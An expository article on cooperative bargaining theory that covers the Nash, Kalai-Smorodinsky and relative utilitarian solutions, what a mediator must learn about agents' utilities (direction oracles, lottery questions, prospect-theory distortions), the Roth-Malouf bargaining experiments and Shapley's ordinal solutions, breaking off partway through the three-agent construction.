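# Cooperative bargaining when the mediator cannot see the agents' utilities

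## The bargaining problem and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Cooperative bargaining is the problem of choosing one outcome for two or more agents who would all gain from some agreement but differ over which agreement is best. Economists use it to model wage negotiations, out-of-court settlements and trade between states. In many of these situations, a neutral mediator questions the agents and proposes or selects the outcome. The standard theory lets the mediator compute which outcome to pick if it knows the numerical value each agent places on each outcome. Mediators often don't know these values, so it is important to identify where the theory uses them.

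*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the paper that started the modern theory, gives a small example. Bill and Jack own nine goods between them and have no money. Each values a bundle at the sum of the values listed below for the goods in it.

| Good | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
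| box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a mediator must propose a trade between Bill and Jack. If Bill gives the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife, Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5. If Bill keeps the ball, the gains are 14 and 4. Both trades leave both people better off, but Bill prefers the second and Jack prefers the first. Nash's solution selects the first because the product of its gains is 60, compared with 56 for the second.

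### Utilities, the feasible set and disagreement

The outcome space is the set of everything the mediator could choose, here every trade and every lottery over trades. An agent's utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that agent, and its cost is the same number with the sign reversed. Nash used the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives utilities from choices between lotteries. For example, an agent might prefer a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to no car. If no car has utility 0 and the Cadillac has utility 1, the Buick's utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting the Buick for sure and a lottery that gives the Cadillac with probability p and no car otherwise. On this scale, the utility of any lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

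The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If u describes an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. This change, called an affine transformation, affects only the zero and the unit of the scale.

With two agents, each outcome gives a pair of utilities, which is a point in the plane. These points form the feasible set S. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), gives the agents' utilities if they reach no agreement. Osborne (2018) builds the model in this order in the lecture slides *ECO2030*, then works with S and d alone. The usual assumptions are that S is closed, bounded and convex, and that it contains at least one point better than d for both agents. Convexity means that the line segment between any two points of S lies inside S. Lotteries guarantee this, since a coin toss between two outcomes gives each agent an expected utility halfway between its utilities from those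 outcomes, and other odds give the other points on the segment.

An outcome is individually rational if it leaves no agent worse off than at the disagreement point d. It is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. In most problems, a whole curve of outcomes meets both conditions. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point of the feasible set S for every pair of S and d.

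The problem no longer includes the physical outcomes at this stage, so two disputes over quite different things receive the same answer if their feasible sets and disagreement points coincide. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, notes how unusual this is in economics, and shows that Nash's system can be restated in terms of goods and lotteries by adding a further independence property. The usual formulation is awkward for a mediator, who typically sees the outcomes but not the utilities. Nash avoided this difficulty by making the idealised assumption that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other".

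### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

Instead of defending a particular division, Nash listed properties that any reasonable solution should have. There are four of them:

- Efficiency: the solution is Pareto optimal. (Nash's own wording is slightly weaker and excludes only points that some other feasible point beats for both agents at once.)
- Symmetry: if exchanging the two agents leaves S and d unchanged, both agents get the same utility. Nash interpreted this as equal bargaining skill.
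- Invariance to affine transformations: a change in the zero or unit of an agent's utility does not change the chosen outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable, but the chosen outcome and the disagreement point remain, then the choice stays the same.

*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) compares invariance to dividing a cake, where two people should get the same pieces whether they weigh it in kilograms or pounds. Nash justified independence by arguing that two people who consider a bargain fair should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the other bargains.

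Nash proved that only one solution has all four properties. Among the individually rational points of S, it selects the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

This rule is invariant to affine transformations of utility. Adding a constant to an agent's utility has no effect because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying the utility by a positive factor *a* multiplies every product by *a*, so the same outcome still maximizes the product. It is harder to show that no other rule satisfies the axioms. *Lecture 3* (Demuynck, 2026) gives the full argument, which runs as follows.

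In any problem, both utilities can be rescaled so that the disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and the point with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). In the rescaled set, no feasible point can have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would allow a small move from (1, 1) towards it. For a small enough move, the increase in the sum would outweigh the second-order term in the product, so the product would rise above 1. This would contradict the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. The feasible set therefore lies inside the triangle of non-negative points with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2.

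That triangle is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry force its solution to be (1, 1). The rescaled feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is its solution too. Invariance permits undoing the rescaling, which turns (1, 1) back into the point with the largest product in the original problem. Efficiency and symmetry alone settle only symmetric problems. Invariance extends the answer to rescaled versions of them, and independence extends it to all other problems.

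Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, proved that individual rationality can replace Nash's efficiency axiom without changing the solution. Each agent must strictly gain, because a rule that always left the agents at the disagreement point would satisfy the other three axioms.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the contested axiom. Kapeller and Steinerberger trace the criticism to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa and attribute much of the Nash solution's popularity to how easy it is to compute. In their example of an odd consequence, the second player's Nash payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.65 even though the feasible set grows.

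A similar case is easy to check by hand. Let the disagreement point be (0, 0), and let the feasible set have corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The Nash solution is (0.7, 0.7). If the set is enlarged so that its corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.6) and (0, 1), then whatever the first agent receives, the second can get at least as much as before, and usually more. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.6), so the second agent's utility falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

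Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and invariance but replaced independence with monotonicity. For two-person problems, these four axioms again leave a unique solution. If the largest utility available to the second agent rises or stays the same for every utility the first agent might get, monotonicity requires that the second agent get no less than before. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Demuynck uses a simpler version: if the feasible set grows while each agent's best attainable utility stays the same, neither agent loses.

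Let m₁ and m₂ be the largest utilities the two agents could get at any individually rational outcome. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto optimal point at which

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

Each agent gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point (m₁, m₂), which is usually infeasible. In the enlarged set above, the solution is about (0.714, 0.714), so both agents gain a little from the enlargement.

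Demuynck's proof resembles the one for the Nash solution, but starts from a smaller set instead of a larger one. After rescaling, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). Let (k, k) be the last feasible point on the diagonal. The four-sided set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so its solution must be (k, k). Adding every point that lies between the disagreement point and some feasible point ensures that the full feasible set contains this smaller set, and creates no new Pareto optimal outcomes. The two sets have the same ideal point, so by monotonicity each agent gets at least k in the full set. Since (k, k) is Pareto optimal, no other point gives both agents at least k, so (k, k) is the solution.

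### Dividing a cake

The two solutions agree in symmetric problems but can differ in asymmetric ones. Suppose agents A and B divide a cake. A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x, or both get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is x and B's is √(1−x), so each agent's utility ranges from 0 with no agreement to 1 with the whole cake.

The Nash solution maximises x√(1−x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so A gets 2/3 of the cake and B gets 1/3. Each agent's largest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires x = √(1−x). This means x² + x − 1 = 0, so A gets about 0.618 of the cake. B gets the remaining 0.382, which B values at 0.618.

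If B's utility were 1 − x instead, the problem would be symmetric and both solutions would give each agent half.

B is risk-averse because its square-root utility function is concave. A coin toss between the whole cake and nothing gives B an expected utility of 1/2, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the cake, since √(1/4) = 1/2. B would therefore give up the coin toss for any guaranteed share above a quarter, whereas A would insist on at least half. B's risk aversion reduces its share under both solutions, and more so under Nash's. This holds when the agents bargain over riskless outcomes, such as shares. When an agreement might leave an agent worse off than disagreement, a risk-averse agent may need better terms to accept it, so risk aversion can work in its favour.

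A monotone transformation is any change in a utility's numbers that keeps the order of outcomes. Affine transformations with a positive factor are a small subset of these, and they also preserve the relative size of steps. In the same example, when B's utility is 1 − x, going from no cake to half is worth as much to B as going from half to all of it, and this remains true if we double every number or add ten. Taking the square root preserves the order of B's shares but changes the steps to about 0.707 and 0.293. This change moved both solutions away from the equal split, so neither is invariant under all monotone transformations.

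### What the mediator has to know

To compute the Nash solution directly, the mediator needs each agent's utilities for the feasible outcomes and for disagreement, all measured on a single scale for that agent. It does not need to know how A's units of utility compare with B's, because the solution does not depend on the units.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also requires each agent's best attainable utility. The mediator must know both which outcome an agent likes best and how far every other candidate falls short of it. Lotteries can measure this shortfall. For each agent, the mediator finds the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the proposed outcome and a lottery that gives its favourite outcome with probability p and disagreement with probability 1 − p. The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome is the efficient outcome at which p is the same for all agents. In the cake example,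 p is 0.618 for both agents.

When the outcome space is large, a mediator would rather improve a proposal step by step than list every outcome. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, write the Nash solution in this form for any number of agents. Let ℓⁱ(x) be agent i's cost at outcome x, let dⁱ be its cost at disagreement, and let ∇ℓⁱ(x) be the gradient of its cost, which gives the direction in which the cost rises fastest and how fast it rises. From the current proposal xₖ, the mediator moves to

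xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αₖ Σᵢ ∇ℓⁱ(xₖ) / (dⁱ − ℓⁱ(xₖ)),

where αₖ is a small step size. Each agent pulls the proposal towards lower cost for itself, and its pull is stronger if it has gained little so far.

For the cake, the sum consists of a pull of 1/x towards A and a pull of 1/(2(1 − x)) towards B. At an equal split these are 2 and 1, so A's share increases. With a step size of 0.1, the share goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.642 and 0.658. At 2/3 both pulls equal 1.5 and the process stops. Every step uses each agent's current cost, disagreement cost and gradient, including the gradient's length. A mediator who knew only that both agents want more cake could not compute any of these steps.

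### Peitler's objection and the relative utilitarian solution

Both solutions assume that each agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Peitler (2024) objects in *Rational Bargaining* that a mediator who follows either solution violates those same axioms. Suppose a mediator has to give a single indivisible item to one of two agents. Both solutions recommend only a fair coin toss, so the mediator must strictly prefer the toss to giving the item directly to either agent. The axioms rule this out, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two direct allocations, and an average cannot exceed both.

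Peitler states this as an axiom called no benefit of randomization, which requires an outcome that is best without lotteries to remain among the best when lotteries become available. The axiom rules nothing out if the feasible set is already convex, as it was for Nash and for Kalai and Smorodinsky, so the formal violation occurs only in later extensions of their solutions to non-convex sets. For example, suppose the feasible points are all pairs between 0 and 1 in which at least one agent gets no more than 0.5. The extended Nash solution selects (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the extended Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects (0.5, 0.5). Once lotteries are available, both solutions select only (0.75, 0.75).

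Combined with efficiency, invariance to scale, weakened forms of symmetry and independence, and a condition that any mixture of two best outcomes is also best, the axiom leads to the relative utilitarian solution. With every disagreement utility set to zero, this solution maximises

u₁/m₁ + u₂/m₂,

the sum of the fractions that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes equal.

Some philosophers and economists accept the clash with rationality because they think an equal chance is part of fairness. Peitler replies that a coin toss appeals for other reasons: people may care about the procedure, a toss stops a biased arbitrator from favouring one side, and it is an obvious way to break a tie. To exclude these reasons, Peitler imagines an unbiased arbitrator, agents who care only about who ends up with the item, and a randomising device that destroys the item with probability c. Both classical solutions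 recommend the device whenever c is below 1, even when the item is almost certain to be destroyed. The relative utilitarian solution never recommends it if c is above zero.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who values the toss only for its result. The alternative also has a drawback. In the cake example, maximising x + √(1−x) gives A three quarters of the cake, so the risk-averse agent does worse than under either classical solution. If both utilities are linear, every division has the same sum of utilities, so giving one agent the whole cake counts as no worse than an equal split. Peitler accepts this result and leaves the choice among such divisions to a tie-breaking rule.

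Like the others, the relative utilitarian solution requires the agents' utilities, and it also requires each agent's best attainable value. Peitler describes a procedure for an arbitrator who lacks this information. Each agent proposes an outcome and a probability for every agent. If all the proposals are identical, the arbitrator carries out the outcome. If there are two different proposals, the one with the higher sum of probabilities is tested, and equal sums lead to disagreement. In the test, the agents take turns accepting or rejecting the proposal. An agent who rejects it gets its favourite outcome with the probability listed for that agent, and disagreement otherwise. That lottery is worth exactly the listed probability, so an agent will reject any proposal that overstates its utility. Under some conditions on the available outcomes, the equilibria of this game are exactly the relative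 utilitarian outcomes that leave every agent strictly better off than disagreement. However, the agents must know one another's utility functions, as Nash assumed in 1950.

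## What a mediator can learn from different kinds of questions

A mediator that does not know the agents' utilities has to ask about them, and the kind of question limits which outcomes it can find. In a combinatorial auction, the organiser asks every party for its full utility function and computes the best allocation in a single step. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) contrasts this with mediated negotiation, in which the mediator asks for preferences over many rounds and stops once it finds a Pareto-optimal outcome.

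In an example from Gupta and colleagues, two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. Agent 1 wants x to be small and has cost x². Agent 2 wants x to be large and has cost (1 − x)². If they fail to agree, each has a cost of 1. Every x is Pareto optimal, because any change helps one agent and hurts the other. Now suppose agent 1's cost is x⁴ instead. The table compares agent 1's answers to five kinds of question under the two costs.

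| Question for agent 1 | Answer with cost x² | Answer with cost x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical value: what is your cost at x = 1/2? | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Lottery: what chance of x = 0, with disagreement otherwise, is as good as x = 1/2 for sure? | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| Comparison: do you prefer x = 0.4 or x = 0.5? | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Preferred direction: which way should x move from 1/2? | towards 0 | towards 0 |
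| Demand at given prices: starting from x = 1, each step of 0.1 towards 0 costs one token. Which x would you buy with three tokens? | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only the numerical values and the lottery answers differ.

### Answers that reveal only an order

A monotone transformation of an agent's utility keeps the order of outcomes, so it does not change the agent's answer to any comparison of riskless outcomes. With enough comparisons, the mediator can rank all the outcomes from worst to best. But it still cannot tell how large the step from the worst outcome to a middling one is relative to the step from there to the best. Asking where disagreement belongs in the ranking does not help. In the example, agent 1 finds disagreement exactly as bad as x = 1 under both costs.

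A direction oracle gives an agent's most preferred direction of change from the current outcome, but not the strength of that preference. On a line the direction can only be left or right, but with several issues it also shows how the agent trades one issue against another. Suppose an agent's cost is x² + 4y², where x and y are distances from its ideal on two issues. At x = y = 1 the gradient is (2, 8). Reversing the sign and dividing by the length gives the preferred direction, about (−0.24, −0.97). The mediator can infer that the agent would accept a small increase in x if y fell by a quarter as much. Squaring the whole cost changes the gradient to (20, 80), which is ten times as long but has the same direction. The rate of exchange stays the same because it depends only on which nearby outcomes the agent finds equally good. It is therefore part of the preference order, which is also why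 a mediator can estimate directions from comparisons alone.

Demands at given prices also reveal only how an agent ranks bundles of goods, because the agent buys the bundle it ranks highest among those it can afford. For example, suppose an agent has 12 tokens to spend on two goods with prices of 1 and 2, and its utility is the product of the amounts it buys. It buys 6 units of the first good and 3 of the second. It would buy the same bundle if its utility were the square root of that product. Demands reveal attitudes to risk only when some of the goods are risky, such as lottery tickets or insurance.

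To learn more from numerical values than from a ranking, the mediator has to know how an agent arrived at its numbers. Someone who scores outcomes out of ten may rank them correctly, but the gaps between the scores may not match their choices between lotteries. Gupta and colleagues add that agents may exaggerate to influence the outcome, and that developers may fit numerical utilities to data that contain only comparisons, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements. If the mediator knows only that the reported numbers are some monotone transformation of the true utilities, it learns no more from them than from a ranking.

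*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2008) argues that a preference order is easier to elicit than a numerical utility and that solutions based on it can be more robust. But the paper also explains that a monotone transformation removes the information about attitudes to risk that the standard solutions use. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that, with two agents, no utility-based solution that is invariant to all such transformations can always leave both agents strictly better off.

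### Why directions cannot locate the standard solutions

When agent 1's cost is x², the problem is symmetric and both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are at x = 1/2. When its cost is x⁴, the agents' gains over disagreement are 1 − x⁴ and 1 − (1 − x)². Each agent's largest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the two gains equal. This requires x² = 1 − x, which gives x ≈ 0.618. For the Nash solution, setting the derivative of the product of the gains to zero gives

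3x⁵ − 5x⁴ − x + 1 = 0,

so x ≈ 0.596. Both solutions have moved towards agent 2's favourite outcome. The preferred directions have not changed at all, since agent 1 still wants to move towards 0 and agent 2 towards 1. A mediator who sees only directions gets identical answers in the two problems, so it has no basis for choosing 0.5 in one and 0.596 in the other.

Gupta and colleagues generalize this observation into an impossibility result. They consider problems in which the outcome space is convex, the Pareto optimal outcomes lie in its interior, and the costs are convex and twice differentiable. No algorithm that uses only direction oracles can find the Nash solution in all of these problems, and the same is true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

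The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a deterministic algorithm could always find one of these solutions. Take any problem and replace one agent's cost ℓ by g(ℓ), where g is a function whose derivative is always positive. By the chain rule, the gradient of the new cost is

∇g(ℓ(x)) = g′(ℓ(x)) ∇ℓ(x).

Since g′ is positive, the new gradient points the same way as the old one, and a direction oracle returns only the direction. Every oracle therefore gives the same answers as before, and the algorithm returns the same outcome. But neither solution is invariant to all monotone transformations, so for some g the correct outcome changes, and the algorithm must be wrong in one of the two problems.

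The new problem is valid only if the transformed cost is also convex, which the general argument does not establish. The x⁴ example meets this condition. It fails the condition on interior points, since every x from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, but letting x range from −1 to 2 fixes this without changing either solution. Randomising the algorithm does not help, because its random choices would have the same distribution in both problems. In at least one of them, it would therefore find the correct outcome with probability at most one half.

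The mistake in the example is fairly small. If the mediator chooses x = 1/2 when agent 1's cost is x⁴, agent 1 gets 94% of its largest possible gain and agent 2 gets 75%, compared with 87% and 84% at the Nash solution. The product of the gains is about 4% below its maximum, and the outcome is still Pareto optimal. The result also assumes that the mediator knows nothing else about the costs. If it knew that each cost was the squared distance from the agent's favourite outcome, it could compute both solutions from those favourites alone. Gupta and colleagues keep the limited information and change the goal. Their Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS) uses only preferred directions and favourite outcomes.

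The mediator should want the same answer in both problems if the difference between x² and x⁴ comes from exaggeration or a badly fitted model, because a solution that ignores the difference is then more reliable. But if the difference reflects how agent 1 would choose when facing a risk, ignoring it discards a real preference.

### Measuring utility with lotteries

A mediator can detect such a preference by asking lottery questions. Set the utility of disagreement to 0 and that of the agent's favourite outcome to 1. The utility of any other outcome is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives its favourite with probability p and disagreement otherwise, as in the Buick example. For agent 1 this utility is 1 − x² under the first cost and 1 − x⁴ under the second, which gives the 0.75 and 0.9375 in the table. Agent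 1 is more risk-averse under the second cost, since it needs a better chance of its favourite outcome before it will gamble.

Few people could name such a probability directly, but a mediator can find it with yes-or-no questions. It first asks whether agent 1 would give up x = 1/2 for a lottery with p = 0.5. The agent refuses under either cost, so the indifference point is higher. The mediator then tries p = 0.75. With cost x⁴ the agent refuses again, but with cost x² it is indifferent, so two questions are enough to tell the costs apart. Each answer halves the range in which the indifference point can lie, so after ten questions the mediator knows it to within 1/1024, or about 0.001.

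If the mediator repeats this for other outcomes, it recovers the agent's utility function up to an affine transformation, which is all that either standard solution requires. The impossibility result therefore applies only to mediators whose yes-or-no questions never involve chance.

The main difficulty is the number of questions. Measuring utility at nine points on the line takes 90 questions per agent. A negotiation over six issues with ten options each has a million possible outcomes, and measuring them all this way would take ten million questions per agent. A practical mediator has to assume some structure in the utilities or measure them only near promising proposals.

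### A definition of the Nash solution without utilities

A mediator can also use lottery choices without first converting them into utilities. *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) describes a bargaining problem by its physical agreements, the disagreement event and the agents' preferences over lotteries. The lottery px gives agreement x with probability p and disagreement otherwise. An agreement y is a Nash solution if, for every x and p, whenever either agent prefers px to y, the other likes py at least as much as x.

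The condition describes an argument between the agents. One agent demands x instead of y and is willing to risk ending the talks with probability 1 − p. The other can reply that it would rather insist on y at the same risk than accept x. The agreement y is a Nash solution if the other agent can answer every such demand this way.

For agents who maximise expected utility, this is equivalent to maximising the product of gains. Set each agent's disagreement utility to 0. Agent 1 prefers px to y when p is greater than u₁(y)/u₁(x). Agent 2 has a reply when p is at least u₂(x)/u₂(y). For agent 2 to have a reply to every such demand, its threshold can be no higher than agent 1's:

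u₂(x)/u₂(y) ≤ u₁(y)/u₁(x).

Multiplying out gives u₁(x)u₂(x) ≤ u₁(y)u₂(y), so no other agreement has a larger product.

In the line example, a mediator could use this condition to test x = 1/2. Suppose agent 2 demands x = 0.6 and the risk of breakdown is 10%. Agent 2's gain is 0.75 at the current proposal and 0.84 at the new one. It is willing to take the risk because its expected gain from the demand, 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756, is more than 0.75. If agent 1's cost is x², holding out is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 to it and conceding is worth 0.64, so it holds out. If its cost is x⁴, holding out is worth about 0.844 and conceding about 0.870, so it concedes. In the second case, the mediator can rule out x = 1/2 as the Nash solution by asking each agent one yes-or-no question. Confirming a solution is much harder, because the condition covers every alternative agreement and every level of risk.

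Rubinstein and colleagues prefer this definition because it puts the Nash solution into everyday language and explains some of its properties. For example, a risk-averse agent does worse because it is less willing to risk a breakdown, so it has fewer replies to the other agent's demands. They call their version the "(ordinal)-Nash" solution, but it is not ordinal in the usual sense of being invariant to all monotone transformations of utility. Changing utility from x² to x⁴ changes the preferences over lotteries, and therefore the solution.

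### When agents do not maximise expected utility

The lottery method works only if agents maximise expected utility, and people often do not. According to prospect theory, the best-known descriptive account of choice under risk, they tend to underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones.

An agent that misweighs probabilities can mislead the mediator. Suppose that agent 1's true cost is x², but it treats a stated probability p as if it were 1 − √(1 − p). It then treats p = 0.9375 as 0.75, and reports that it is indifferent between the lottery with that stated probability and x = 1/2. At every outcome, its answers match those of an agent with cost x⁴ that weighs probabilities correctly. If the mediator assumes that agent 1 weighs probabilities correctly, it will place the Nash solution at 0.596 instead of 0.5.

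One warning sign is that two ways of asking give different utilities. In the probability equivalence method, used above, the mediator fixes the outcome and varies the chance of winning. In the certainty equivalence method, it fixes the lottery and looks for a sure outcome that the agent finds equally good. For an even chance of x = 0 or disagreement, that outcome is x ≈ 0.707 if the cost is x² and 0.841 if it is x⁴. The two methods should produce the same utility function, but in practice they often do not. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) gives numerical corrections for both methods, for cases where an interviewer cannot go back over a person's answers to correct biases. In the paper's experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy.

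Such corrections require a reliable model of the agents' biases, and they treat the distortion as an error that the agent would not want to influence the outcome. Rubinstein and colleagues instead take choices between lotteries as they are, and extend their definition to a family of preferences that violate expected utility. This avoids having to decide what an agent's "true" utility is, but the mediator may find no solution or several. Hanany and Safra (2000), in *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, worked out the conditions under which such a solution exists and is unique.

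### What bargainers know about each other's prizes

People who bargain may also care about facts that their utilities leave out. To test this, an experimenter needs to know the utilities in advance. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe how they arranged this in a 1979 experiment. Pairs of players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning their own cash prize. If they failed to agree, neither won anything. Each player could only win their prize or get nothing, so a player with 40 tickets had a utility of 0.4, whatever their attitude to risk.

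Each participant played four games against different anonymous opponents, exchanging messages through computer terminals. In games 1 and 2, both prizes were $1. In games 3 and 4, player 1's prize was $1.25 and player 2's was $3.75. In games 2 and 4, player 2 could receive at most 60 tickets. The full-information group knew both prizes, while players in the partial-information group knew only their own. The Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets in every game. In games 3 and 4, the players' expected winnings would be equal if player 1 received 75 tickets and player 2 received 25.

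| Average tickets for player 1 minus player 2 | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information (11 pairs) | 0.00 | 1.91 | 34.60 | 21.64 |
| Partial information (8 pairs) | 0.00 | −1.32 | −2.50 | 2.50 |

Agreements were much closer to equal expected winnings when players knew both prizes than when they did not. The feasible utilities and the disagreement point were the same in both groups, so no bargaining solution based only on them can explain the difference.

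The partial-information results seemed to support Nash, but the sample was small and an equal split of tickets is also an obvious compromise. In their 1982 study, Roth and Malouf tested the two explanations by having players divide chips worth a few cents each. In two of the games, player 1 had to give up two chips for each extra chip player 2 received. If utility is proportional to money over such small sums, the Nash solution in the unrestricted version gives player 1 75 chips and player 2 37.5. Players who did not know the value of each other's chips mostly took 50 each. This is strong evidence that the earlier players were simply dividing the tickets equally and matched Nash's prediction by coincidence.

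*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews this work and two later experiments, and reports that the kind of information also matters. When prizes consisted of chips, knowing how many chips the opponent could win had no significant effect unless the players also knew what the chips were worth. In another experiment, where one player could win $20 and the other $5, the agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both amounts. A mediator who reveals one agent's stakes to another may therefore change which proposals they will accept, even if their utilities stay the same.

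Roth and Schoumaker attribute the effect to expectations. They imagine someone who has won 80% of the money in many earlier negotiations, unaware that the opponents were working for the experimenter. A new opponent who knows this record takes a large risk by demanding more than 20%. In their experiment, different expectations could sustain themselves in this way, and players with different expectations received different payoffs.

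## Solutions that use only the order of preferences

A mediator that can learn only how each agent ranks the outcomes needs an ordinal solution, meaning one that stays the same under every monotone transformation of utility. Neither of the standard solutions is ordinal. Every ordinal solution for two agents has a serious defect, but there are many good ones for three or more.

### Shapley's impossibility result for two agents

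Suppose two agents divide a cake and each agent's utility is its share. The efficient outcomes satisfy u₁ + u₂ = 1, and disagreement gives (0, 0). Replacing u₁ by u₁² and u₂ by 2u₂ − u₂² changes neither agent's ranking, because both functions increase between 0 and 1. If agent 1's share is x, the new utilities are x² and 2(1 − x) − (1 − x)² = 1 − x², which again add up to 1. The new problem therefore has the same feasible set and disagreement point as the old one.

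A bargaining solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, so it must select the same pair of utilities in both problems. Suppose it selects (1/2, 1/2). Under the original utilities, each agent gets half the cake. Under the new ones, agent 1 has a utility of 1/2 only if x² = 1/2, so agent 1 gets about 71% of the cake. But the agents rank the divisions as before, so an ordinal solution should select the same division in both problems.

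The same contradiction arises at every point that the transformation moves. The transformation leaves a point fixed only if u₁² = u₁ and 2u₂ − u₂² = u₂, so each utility must be 0 or 1. Of the four such points, (1, 0) and (0, 1) give one agent everything, (0, 0) is the disagreement point, which is inefficient, and (1, 1) is infeasible.

The argument works for any two-agent frontier, not only a straight one, as Safra and Samet illustrate in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*. Each value of u₁ on the frontier corresponds to exactly one value of u₂. So for any monotone transformation of agent 1's utility that moves every value except the two extremes, a matching transformation of agent 2's utility can put every transformed point back on the frontier.

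In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) concluded that a theory of bargaining needs more than a ranking of preferences, because bargainers must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it".

The proof requires a continuum of outcomes. If there are only five efficient outcomes, and agent 2 ranks them in the opposite order to agent 1, a mediator can propose the middle one using only the rankings. However, the proposal then depends on which outcomes are on the list. The middle outcome gives agent 1 half the cake if agent 1's possible shares are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but 80% if they are 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.

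### Shapley's construction for three agents

With three agents, the frontier is a surface, and it is much harder to transform the utilities without changing it. If the frontier is u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1, a change in agent 2's utility must offset any change in agent 1's at every level of agent 3's utility, and the same must hold for the other pairs. Only the transformation that leaves all three utilities unchanged meets this condition.

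Shapley used this extra rigidity to construct a solution that is ordinal, efficient and symmetric. The solution first appeared in a 1982 book by Martin Shubik, and *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) names it after both of them.

The construction starts from the disagreement point a = (a₁, a₂, a₃) and finds its ground point. This is the point x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) for which

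(a₁, x₂, x₃), (x₁, a₂, x₃) and (x₁, x₂, a₃)

are all efficient. In other words, if any one agent stays at its disagreement utility, the other two can get exactly their utilities in x. The next step finds the ground point of x in the same way, and the solution is the limit of the sequence.

Suppose three agents divide a cake, so that u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1 and disagreement gives everyone 0. The first ground point must satisfy x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₁ + x₃ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, so each coordinate is 0.5. For the next ground point, 0.5 plus two new coordinates must equal 1, so each new coordinate is 0.25.

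| Step | Utility of each agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.9375 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1 |

Each value is half the difference between 1 and the previous value, so the distance to 1/3 halves at every step. The points with a total above 1 are infeasible, but they are only intermediate steps in the calculation.

Every three-agent problem has exactly one ground point for each starting point. With agent 3 at its disagreement utility, each efficient division between agents 1 and 2 gives two numbers. The first is what agent 3 could get if agent 2 fell back to disagreement while agent 1 kept its utility. The second is what agent 3 could get if agent 1 fell back while agent 2 kept its utility. As the division moves in agent 1's favour, the first number falls and the second rises, so they are equal at exactly one division.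 For the cake, the two numbers are 1 − x₁ and x₁, which are equal when x₁ = 1/2.

A mediator can carry out the construction without any utilities. For the first step, it looks for three efficient outcomes A, B and C with these properties:

- Agent 1 is indifferent between A and disagreement, and between B and C.
- Agent 2 is indifferent between B and disagreement, and between A and C.
- Agent 3 is indifferent between C and disagreement, and between A and B.

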